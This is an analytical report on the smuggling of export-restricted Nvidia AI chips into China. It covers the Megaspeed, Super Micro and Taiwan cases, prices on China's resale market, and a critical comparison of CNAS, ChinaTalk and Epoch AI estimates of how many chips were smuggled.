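In November 2026 Bloomberg found restricted chips in China at a site with links to Megaspeed's founder. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from a Shanghai bank, and the hardware it offered as security included a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, at a data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that the bank's filings included the rack's serial number.

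Bloomberg's reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack. According to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026), Gigabyte said it obeys the law but declined to name the rack's first customer. Nobody has established how the rack got to China, who took it there, or whether Megaspeed ever owned it. Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

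In late 2025, a second company, Shanghai Kezhan, borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. To get the loan, it described a server with GB200 chips at the same site and listed 32 servers with H200s. The United States had barely begun to relax its H200 policy by then, so those servers probably also came in without a licence. Neither borrower seems to have worried about disclosing its chips to Chinese officials.

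The filings are good evidence that someone broke the export rules, since BIS would almost certainly have refused a licence for Blackwell chips. But they are weak evidence that Megaspeed did, because a rack that Gigabyte sold could have passed through several owners, and 72 chips are a tiny fraction of what Megaspeed bought.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement, the company said that six months of on-site inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found "no evidence of any violations", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). It also said that Alice Huang left in August 2025. Singapore's home affairs ministry found insufficient evidence that she had committed offenses over the declared destinations of Megaspeed's servers, but its other investigations continue. US officials reportedly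 suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

On 23 November 2026 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex over concerns that they might divert advanced computing equipment. Alibaba disputes the decision on Apex and says the company never diverted chips in violation of US rules. Blacklisting requires much less proof than a conviction. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in late 2024, and the investigation has since passed to the Justice Department.

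### The charges in Taiwan

Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026, including employees of Nvidia and Super Micro. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, says that the Nvidia employee is reportedly a senior manager and that the group allegedly helped forge documents to cover up the exports. The servers allegedly traveled through Japan, Indonesia and Hong Kong.

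The case involves fewer chips than Hao Global bought, but if the charges hold up, smugglers had help inside both the company that designs the chips and a company that builds the servers. A false document from either company would be more convincing than one from a stranger. Taiwan's government wants to criminalize unauthorized exports of advanced AI chips to China, which suggests that existing law covers them poorly.

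### How many chips

Prosecutors usually give values in dollars, so converting them to chips gives only rough estimates. Lui, the owner of EarthMade, allegedly paid about $280,000 per server in one order, or $35,000 per chip if the servers held the usual eight. Megaspeed's imports in November 2025 come to about $45,000 per chip. The ranges for Super Micro in this table use those two prices.

| Channel | Amount | Chips (approx.) | Public evidence of arrival in China |
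| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super Micro to Company-1, late April to mid-May 2025 | $510 million | 11,000–14,500 | Prosecutors' allegation, one guilty plea |
| Super Micro to Company-1, all of 2024 and 2025 | $2.5 billion | 56,000–71,000 | Alleged for an unstated share |
| Megaspeed, missing from Nvidia's count | Not stated | 50,000 | None |
| Megaspeed, imports to Malaysia in November 2025 | $787 million | 17,500 | None |
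| Shanghai data center | One rack and at least 33 servers | 330 | Loan documents |
| Taiwan case | 74 servers | 590 | Prosecutors' allegation |

The two Megaspeed rows may overlap, and the first Super Micro row is part of the second. Even for the $510 million, the number of chips is uncertain. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers" when prosecutors announced the charges, but 11,000 chips would fill about 1,400 servers.

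Still, if the allegation is roughly right and most of the servers held B200s, three weeks of shipments would have supplied nearly all of the 13,000 B200s that a covert program might need. Getting that many through companies the size of Hao Global would take about eleven of them.

The known cases may exaggerate how concentrated the trade is. Reporters searching trade records can find a company that imports $787 million of chips in a month, but not a hundred companies that each buy a few servers. Large channels probably carry a large share of the trade, because supply and plausible demand are concentrated in a few firms, but the public record is too incomplete to determine that share.

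### What Nvidia has said about smuggling

The size of Blackwell systems probably wouldn't prevent smuggling, though Jensen Huang once claimed they were too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms and is about the size of a very large refrigerator, but the people in these cases used freight companies, which routinely handle loads of that size.

Nvidia was also slow to accept that anything was wrong at Megaspeed. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In November 2026 it still called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year".

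Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 amid the controversy over Megaspeed and returned 11 days later. On 3 December he testified to the Senate Banking Committee and told its chairman, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He added in his written testimony that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

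Huang conceded less about Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public by saying earlier that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. He replied that his statements were not lies and that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. In the written version, which is more careful, he says he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, acknowledges that recent reports raise more questions, and promises further investigation.

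Huang also testified that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting or would divert them. This is close to the legal test of what a seller knew, but red flags also count, and Huang described one. According to Mollman, he said that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centers, where Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine certain boxes.

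That is hard to reconcile with what Nvidia told Bloomberg five months after the cutoff, when everything was supposedly in its place. Nvidia's general counsel also reportedly gave a White House official a different reason in about August 2026, which was bad publicity around Alice Huang. Nvidia may have had both reasons, and it may have opened the boxes later, but it has not publicly explained what was in them.

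Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee on national security and export controls. Huang also pointed to Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software that helps locate its chips.

### Why the checks failed

Compliance staff at Super Micro were right to hold Company-1's shipments, but they worked for the same company as the people who allegedly got the holds lifted. Sales staff gain from a large order, and a senior executive can usually get around a junior colleague's objection. An outside auditor would be harder to overrule, provided that neither the seller nor the buyer could choose a lenient one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could accredit independent auditors for this work, though no such system exists yet.

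Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the staged warehouse that inspectors should check the identity of the company's representatives against names submitted in advance, test whether the equipment works, and look for signs of tampering on labels and serial-number stickers. Testing would probably have exposed the dummies, but it takes time. Company-1's servers were supposedly in storage, so inspectors would have had to unpack some and connect them to power.

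The same paper proposes another check, which requires no visit. The buyer must send back randomly chosen chips at short notice, and a replica would not pass. The paper rates both this check and on-site inspection as highly effective, but recommends reserving inspections for risky exports because of the labor involved. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake, particularly now that people can generate convincing footage with AI.

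Inspections don't help much if the inspector does not know how many chips should be there. BIS's filings do not give a current count, and most data centers are not required to keep one. At Megaspeed, an inspector working from Nvidia's count could have found every chip on the list and still missed 50,000. Megaspeed offers its clean inspections as proof that nothing went to China, but how much they show depends on how complete the inspectors' lists were.

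Serial numbers would make better lists possible. Bloomberg used one serial number and a public database to identify Gigabyte as the maker of a rack in Shanghai, and could probably have traced the rack further if Gigabyte had named its customer. But the reporters had the number because a company had offered its chips as collateral for a loan, which a state-funded covert program would have no reason to do.

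## The resale market inside China

The Shanghai companies could list banned chips as security for their loans partly because selling them is not a crime in China. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by the hardware-review channel Gamers Nexus, calls the trade "just a market". A dealer in Shenzhen can advertise an H100 server, sign a contract for it and deliver it much like any other computer.

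### From importer to user

An importer typically sells to a distributor, who sells to a data-center company or directly to a user. Brokers find customers and arrange deals, often without owning any stock.

A subsidiary of Century Huatong, a Chinese games company linked to Megaspeed, was allegedly a major distributor inside China, according to *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), a Korean account of a Financial Times investigation. The newspaper's anonymous sources also said that many of the chips Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate had imported ended up in China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

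Sellers usually offer complete, ready-to-run servers, but some hardware may arrive in pieces. The Information reported in December 2025 that the AI company DeepSeek had built a model with thousands of chips that smugglers took out of servers abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and that it "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). If the report is right, someone in China had to put the chips back into working servers, which the country's large server industry could do.

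Many of the largest Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia servers on their own books because they fear US sanctions, industry sources told Reuters in a report carried by The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. This creates an opportunity for smaller data-center companies to own the servers and rent them out.

### What three newspapers found

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors were advertising restricted Nvidia chips online. Its reporters contacted 25 of them. Buyers could usually get chips within weeks, and some sellers offered eight-chip servers for about $300,000, according to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024). Many sellers had only dozens of chips. One student earned $600 for a job involving six A100s, by the count in Epoch AI's smuggling study, *Diversion and resale* (2026). Semafor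 concluded that such quantities were too small for a technology giant but could supply a startup or a small research institute.

A month later the New York Times reported much bigger deals in Swanson and Fu's *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*. The paper interviewed more than 85 officials, executives and analysts, reviewed corporate records, and visited companies in Beijing, Kunshan and Shenzhen. Its reporters found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips, and spoke to 11. One vendor in Shenzhen said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Another business owner said he had shipped servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed the reporters photographs and a message arranging the $103 million delivery in April 2024.

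The two newspapers probably counted many of the same sellers, and a count of stores is weak evidence of volume. The $103 million order is better evidence, though the seller who reported it might have wanted to impress. To estimate stock, CNAS researchers looked at three Chinese marketplaces in December 2024 and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave a quantity, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for listings of individual cards. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers can list the same chips, and some may list chips they only hope to get.

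The Financial Times had stronger evidence in July 2025 because it reviewed sales contracts and company filings and spoke to people who knew of the deals. It found that at least $1 billion of advanced Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20 in April, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) reports that in May several distributors began selling B200s to suppliers of data centers that serve Chinese AI companies. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million.

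Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into roughly 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. Some of these chips may have been in the servers that prosecutors say left Super Micro for China that spring. The newspaper saw several brands on sale, including Super Micro's, but nobody has published enough detail to show how much the two totals overlap.

### Prices

The table compares prices in China with prices for the same hardware elsewhere. The first two comparisons use Epoch AI's figures for what a server maker would have charged.

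| Date | Goods | Price in China | Price elsewhere | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | Over 2,000 chips, in servers | $103 million | About $50 million | 2.1 |
| 2024 | 4,800 chips | $230 million | $180 million | 1.3 |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | About $550,000 | 1.0 |
| April 2026 | B300 server | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | About $550,000 | 1.8 |
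| June 2026 | Nvidia's own B300 server | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | About $550,000 | 2.0 |
| November 2026 | B300 server | Up to $3.4 million | Not stated | 5 to 6 |

These figures come from single deals and journalists' estimates, and the June ratio assumes that Nvidia's own server costs about as much as other brands' servers. But the changes since late 2025 are too large to be only noise.

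The H20 ban removed an important legal alternative to smuggled chips. Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the US government halted sales in April 2025. The surge in B200 sales came right after the halt. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall, according to Epoch AI. Beijing then restricted H20 imports, and it is unclear whether the demand came back.

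By late 2025, a B300 server cost hardly more in China than in the United States. Smugglers would make little money at that price unless they could buy well below list price, so supply must have been plentiful.

The price of a B300 server nearly doubled by April 2026, even though Washington had reopened legal sales of the H200 in January. The Next Web (2026) attributes the rise to the arrest of Super Micro's co-founder in March, tighter enforcement and strong demand from Chinese AI companies. Very few legal H200s had arrived, so they could not relieve the shortage. By June Chinese customs was holding back even approved chips, and buyers were paying up to 600,000 yuan ($82,000) for servers with A100s, a chip about five years old. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports, citing the Financial Times, that this was roughly triple the price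 in late 2025. Some companies modified gaming cards to run AI models. Reopening legal sales therefore seems to bring down black-market prices only if the chips reach buyers, which a licence from Washington does not guarantee.

The November price comes from *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). It is the top of a range of asking prices, so it may be higher than what buyers paid. A jump that month is still plausible, because the new US rule on foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies would push some of those companies toward buying hardware in China.

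The same rule had the opposite effect outside China, where sellers began offering thousands of B300s, many of them meant for data centers that rent to Chinese customers (Stan, 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). At the highest asking price, anyone who could move a B300 server into China would take in about $2.8 million more than it cost in the United States, which is a strong incentive to find new routes.

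### Universities and other state buyers

Chinese public institutions also buy restricted chips, and some publish their procurement records. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that studies illicit networks, examined Chinese procurement contracts dated from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. Its report, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million). The buyers were in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing.

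The chips were often a small item in a large order, and many of the suppliers were regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. A state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s for what it called a "communications management platform". Its supplier belonged to Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked technology group, and was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract.

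Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers. C4ADS (2026), a summary of the wider investigation, says the findings almost certainly understate the trade, because the researchers counted only chips named in the documents over about six months. In a bigger search, Costello (2026), for the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found 374 companies involved in the trade. In many cases, the armed forces had named the Nvidia product they wanted on their own official procurement site.

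Being on a US blacklist does not seem to prevent such purchases. Baptista's *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the Chinese military, bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000). It paid over $61,000 a chip, while Hao Global paid an average of about $23,000 in its second order. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) cautions that the purchase record does not confirm that the chips were delivered or where they came from. CNN found at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips, as quoted in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

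These records show that sellers will supply the state, including the military. They would be little help in finding a covert program, which could buy without publishing a tender.

### Repairs and support

Unlike customers of Nvidia's authorized sellers, buyers of smuggled servers cannot get faulty hardware repaired or replaced. Nvidia said in April 2026 that it "does not provide any service or support for such systems" and called diversion "a recipe for failure", according to Invezz's *Nvidia B300 server prices in China surge amid supply crunch* (2026).

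Nvidia has an interest in making smuggled chips sound useless, and the Chinese market has found partial substitutes for its support. Since May 2025, dealers promoting B200s on social media have offered their own testing and after-sales support, according to DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*. Gamers Nexus visited independent repair shops that salvage valuable components from the dead circuit boards of banned chips. Such shops can keep older cards working, but it is less clear whether they can maintain thousands of Blackwell chips in liquid-cooled racks.

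A large buyer would probably respond by buying spare servers and stripping them for parts. This raises the cost and may lengthen interruptions when something breaks. But customers have paid about twice the list price for servers that Nvidia won't service, so they evidently expect to get good use out of them.

### Buying secretly on an open market

The market's main attraction for a covert program is that other people have already smuggled the chips into China. One vendor told the New York Times that he could deliver in two weeks. The program could pay a Chinese distributor in yuan and collect the servers from a warehouse in Shenzhen. Unlike the payments to Hsu, its money would never pass through an American bank, and an exporter arrested in Texas or California might not know who the final customer was.

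This separation weakens as orders grow. The Information, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that one broker arranged a $120 million purchase of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance company, an order large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. A program could split its purchases among many dealers, but then more people would know about them.

The program would also need a large share of the chips on the market. Epoch AI assumes that 55% of the chips in the $1 billion of sales in spring 2025 were B200s, or about 13,000. That is almost exactly the number needed for the 100-day training run described earlier, so a program would have had to outbid everyone else for three months. Its 1,600 servers would cost about $0.9 billion at the US list price for a B300 server, $1.8 billion at the June 2026 price in China, and as much as $5.4 billion at the highest November price. A state could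 afford any of these. But buying so many servers quickly would push up prices that journalists and foreign governments can follow, although they might attribute the rise to ordinary demand.

Buying gradually would be less conspicuous but would produce mismatched hardware. Most sellers interviewed in the press reports that CNAS reviewed work with several distributors, so a program might end up with different chip generations and server brands, and some used chips from retired data centers. During training, chips constantly exchange results, so the slower ones hold up the rest. The program would also need fast networking equipment, which is also under export controls. The contracts C4ADS found included an Nvidia network switch for a Peking University medical project, so such equipment is available, at least in small numbers.

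Dealers in this market talk freely, and have shown reporters their stock, messages and order sizes. Stan recounts that in November 2026 a vendor in Shenzhen told a reporter he also sold to Russians and Iranians. The dealers have had little reason to be discreet because they were breaking no Chinese law. A state could hide its name behind middlemen, but the dealers would still know that somebody was buying servers by the hundred.

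## Estimates of how many chips were smuggled

Every published total is an extrapolation from court cases, news reports and online listings. Dealers in China will give reporters rough figures for their own sales, but nobody adds up the sales of all dealers. Epoch AI's median estimate is the highest, at 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025. It could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction, mostly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been discovered.

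### From hundreds to hundreds of thousands

In an October 2023 CNAS report, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's best guess was that smugglers would bring only hundreds of restricted chips into China that year, or plausibly the low thousands. Independent entrepreneurs seemed to be doing most of the smuggling. Grunewald and Fist expected the trade to grow as AI became a higher priority in China, the legal chips fell further behind the banned ones, and many more controlled chips became available worldwide to divert. They thought thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year could get through if Chinese buyers made a concerted effort.

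That forecast, which gave even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, was probably too low. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee says that journalists at The Information had interviewed people from eight smuggling networks by mid-2024, and that each network gave evidence of H100 deals worth over $100 million. At about $50,000 a chip, the price in one such deal, the eight networks together would have sold at least 16,000 H100s.

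In June 2025, CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, eleven times the middle of its earlier forecast. The figure is the median result of a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The 90% interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results, ran from about 20,000 to 800,000 chips.

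The simulation covers two routes. In the first, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips abroad and dealers sell them in China. CNAS assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In the second, cloud companies in Southeast Asia act as fronts. CNAS assumed one to ten of these companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting between 40% and 99% of them. It gave a 75% chance that only the dealer route mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both did, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

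The top of CNAS's range for sales per dealer is very generous. Press reports suggested an average of around 200 chips a year per dealer, which CNAS used as the bottom of its range. It set the top much higher because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips. The geometric midpoint is a sensible central value for a range this wide, because it is as many times larger than the bottom as it is smaller than the top. That gives about 75 dealers selling 1,565 chips each per year, or 118,000 chips in total. At 200 chips each, the same dealers would sell 15,000.

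But CNAS probably gave the cloud route too little weight. The two largest cases to emerge since, Super Micro and Megaspeed, both involve large orders by Southeast Asian companies. So the two assumptions may be wrong in opposite directions, and the total could be about right only because the errors cancel.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written by Aqib Zakaria in spring 2026, extended the estimate to 2025. Its simulation gave a median of 312,000 H100 equivalents for that year, and adding CNAS's 140,000 brought the total to 452,000. The median for 2025 had been 240,000 before the Super Micro charges became public, but Zakaria then raised the lower limit, which increased the median by 30%. He warns that a single news story can change the result this much.

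The estimates differ partly because they use different units. ChinaTalk treated CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, but about a third of them were A100s, which are much slower than H100s. Epoch AI converts the same CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100e, which would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000 H100e. Epoch's own estimate of 660,000 H100e represents about 466,000 chips, because many of them were faster B200s. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips, which could be Epoch's count of chips or ChinaTalk's count of H100e.

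| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS, October 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds of chips, plausibly low thousands | Not stated |
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | 2025 | 312,000 H100e | 176,000–565,000 |
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |

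Epoch AI's earlier estimate, in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, was much lower, at tens of thousands of smuggled chips.

### Counting from the alleged cases

Epoch's newer estimate is the most detailed. It uses two methods, one based on evidence of diversion and the other on resale inside China. A smuggled chip normally goes through both stages, so the two methods should produce similar estimates.

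Epoch AI used indictments and news reports to list twelve cases of chip diversion, leaving out attempts that had clearly failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 H100e, the Megaspeed case for 111,000, and the other ten together for about 30,000.

Epoch then makes two general corrections. It assumes that about 80% of the alleged amount is real, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. It also assumes that only about a quarter of all diverted chips have come to light; a note gives the median as 24.5%. Applying both to the full list gives:

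282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 920,000 H100e

Epoch reports a lower median for this method, 530,000, mostly because it discounts individual cases further. For Super Micro, Epoch assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers went to China, so on average it counts three-quarters of the alleged amount. For Megaspeed, it counts anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips, or half on average. These discounts reduce the list's total from 282,000 to about 191,000 H100e, and the formula then gives about 625,000.

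The rest of the gap seems to come from the detection share, for which Epoch has published two ranges. The main text gives 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%. The note gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The note's figures are consistent, since 24.5% is the geometric midpoint of 10% and 60%, but the geometric midpoint of 10% and 80% is about 28%, not 25%.

Epoch's published estimate of 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, fits an upper limit of 80% better than one of 60%. Recalculating with a limit of 80%, and treating every amount within each case's range as equally likely, gives a median of about 540,000 and a 90% interval of roughly 180,000 to 1.6 million. With a limit of 60%, the median is about 620,000 and the interval starts at around 230,000. So the model probably used 80%, and the figures in the note may be left over from another version.

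The next table shows how much depends on this one input. Both columns include the 80% discount for doubtful claims.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total from the full list (H100e) | Total after case-by-case discounts (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.26 million | 1.53 million |
| 24.5% | 920,000 | 625,000 |
| 28% | 800,000 | 540,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 |

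Going from 80% to 10% multiplies the total by eight, while moving across Epoch's full range for doubtful claims multiplies it by only about 1.5.

### Counting from the dealers

Epoch's second method borrows CNAS's dealer model. For 2024 it uses the same 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling and never go near a dealer, so Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82% of the chips, with an interval of 57% to 96%. Using the geometric midpoints:

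75.5 dealers × 1,565 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 144,000 chips

The full simulation should come out somewhat higher, because a few very large dealers raise the total more than small ones lower it. Epoch assumed that dealers' sales partly move together, and modeled a shock to the whole market plus individual variation for each dealer. Treating dealers as independent would understate the uncertainty in the total, because their good and bad years would mostly cancel out, while assuming that their sales all rise and fall together would overstate it.

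Epoch's estimate of the number of dealers in 2025 is less precise, at 20 to 200, because fewer journalists were counting them. Epoch also allows for bigger dealers between April and July, when the H20 was banned, selling at a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year. This fits the Financial Times's findings about Gate of the Era, whose sales of nearly $400 million in three months would be about 9,600 chips at the average price in that report, or 38,000 a year.

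The dealer method gives a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The median is higher and the interval wider than in the diversion estimate because the dealer method multiplies two very uncertain numbers.

### Putting the two together

Epoch AI combines the methods by repeatedly drawing one random result from each and averaging them, with more weight on diversion. Despite this weighting, the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the dealer method's 700,000 than to the diversion method's 530,000.

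This happens because both sets of results have a long tail of very high values. Suppose each method were equally likely to give 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million. Each would have a median of 500,000. But if the results were averaged in pairs, the median of the nine equally likely averages would be 650,000, because a single high value pulls up the average of a pair.

Averaging the two methods' estimates also makes the result look more certain. The combined interval starts at 290,000 chips, while the separate intervals start at 180,000 and 230,000. The combined figure is higher because random draws from the two methods are rarely both very low. The added certainty is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated.

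Both estimates rely partly on the same broker deals, of about 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. The diversion method counts these deals as cases, and CNAS used them to set its range for dealers' sales. If the brokers exaggerated the deals, both estimates are too high. A more cautious reading would treat the diversion method's lower limit of 180,000 chips as a real possibility.

Epoch also writes that the true total is "almost certain" to be above 300,000. Its own results don't support that much confidence, because the combined interval leaves a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000. The diversion method alone gives about a one in five chance that it is below 300,000.

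CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch reached similar numbers, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate counts would be. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, Epoch's dealer method uses CNAS's ranges, and all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations.

### Double counting and untested claims

Epoch can count the same chip under both of its methods, and probably does for some chips in Super Micro servers. This does not inflate the total, because Epoch averages the two estimates rather than adding them. Double counting within the list of cases could inflate it, but the brokers who might have bought from one of the larger schemes account for only about 9,000 chips.

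Double counting is a bigger risk in the dealer method. A server may pass through several dealers, and if reporters find more than one of them, the same eight chips can be counted as sales for each. The formula has no term for this. CNAS did allow for dealers who run several storefronts or have nothing to sell, which is partly why its range goes down to half the number found online.

The allegations are not equally well supported. Hao Global's guilty plea covers less than 1% of the computing power on Epoch's list. In the Super Micro case, one man has pleaded guilty, but prosecutors have quantified only $510 million of the $2.5 billion. Epoch's lower limit of $1.25 billion is based on the indictment's allegation that the defendants diverted "most of the servers" that Company-1 ordered at their direction.

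Some physical evidence supports that claim. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that $2.5 billion of servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, while all of Thailand has a few hundred. If the reports that Company-1 is the Thai firm OBON are right, it is hard to see where the company could have run them all.

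Epoch may still have overestimated the number of chips in those servers. Its estimate of 80,000 chips for $2.5 billion implies a price of about $31,000 each. At the prices of $35,000 to $45,000 in the EarthMade and Megaspeed cases, the same sum would buy 56,000 to 71,000 chips. Epoch also counts a B200 as 2.5 H100e rather than 2.3.

Megaspeed affects the estimate more. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, and Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia "counted every one". If that is true and none of the 50,000 went to China, the median for the diversion method falls from about 540,000 H100e to about 380,000. If all of them went to China, the median rises to about 700,000. This one unresolved audit can move the estimate by more than 300,000 H100e because the model multiplies every detected chip by about three to allow for undetected ones.

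### The detection share

Epoch AI based its estimate of the share of smuggling that is detected partly on research into other crimes. About 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. Epoch considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because diverting chips also involves lying on business records. It adds that detecting shipments is easier than intercepting them, since investigators who catch a repeat offender can use the records to find shipments that arrived long before.

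The argument for using fraud as a comparison is reasonable, but the rates do not transfer very well. A tax authority knows who its taxpayers are and can audit a random sample of them to estimate how much it normally misses. Nobody has done this for AI chips. The published cases are the ones that an informant, a suspicious seller or a reporter happened to find.

Limited enforcement capacity suggests that US authorities detect only a small share of smuggled chips. CNAS counted just six US export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and BIS reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on its staff in May 2024. American investigators can also do little inside China.

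Public records also cover very little of the smuggling. C4ADS's *Covert Compute* (2026) found trade records of just 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong or mainland China through Malaysia, India or Vietnam from 2023 to 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, which would buy fewer than 400 chips in servers. The Financial Times found about 75 times that value in three months by talking to people in the trade and reading contracts.

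Large schemes are hard to hide. They need a lot of money, power and people, and a customer in Thailand that suddenly spends billions of dollars on chips attracts attention. If most smuggled chips went through a handful of such schemes, investigators could have found more than half of the total by catching only two or three, even if they never caught hundreds of small dealers. That would put the share they found near the top of Epoch's range.

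The share of smuggling assumed to be detected also has to change as new cases appear. The Super Micro charges roughly doubled the computing power on Epoch's list. Someone who always divided by 25% would then have doubled the estimate, although nothing had changed in China. The new case should have raised both the estimated total and the share assumed to be detected, but there is no good way to tell how much to raise each.

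Random inspections would help show how many chips have been smuggled. CNAS calculated in 2023 that if smugglers had taken 10,000 chips from a stock of 1 million, an inspector who checked 229 chosen at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. Each chip would have a 99% chance of being in place, so the chance that all 229 were in place would be 0.99^229, or about 10%. Inspectors could use a larger sample to estimate how many chips were missing, without having to guess what share of smuggling is detected. But they would need a reliable list of chips to choose from.

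### New figures since the autumn of 2026

None of the three groups seems to have published a new total since the disclosures about Megaspeed in October and November 2026. Several newer figures are relevant to the old totals, and most of them are reasons to raise those totals.

The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* gives the largest estimate, linking Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder, to shipments of at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. According to Grunewald, two people who know her said she helped arrange the shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* says the chips were mostly H100s and H200s, so they would amount to about 240,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

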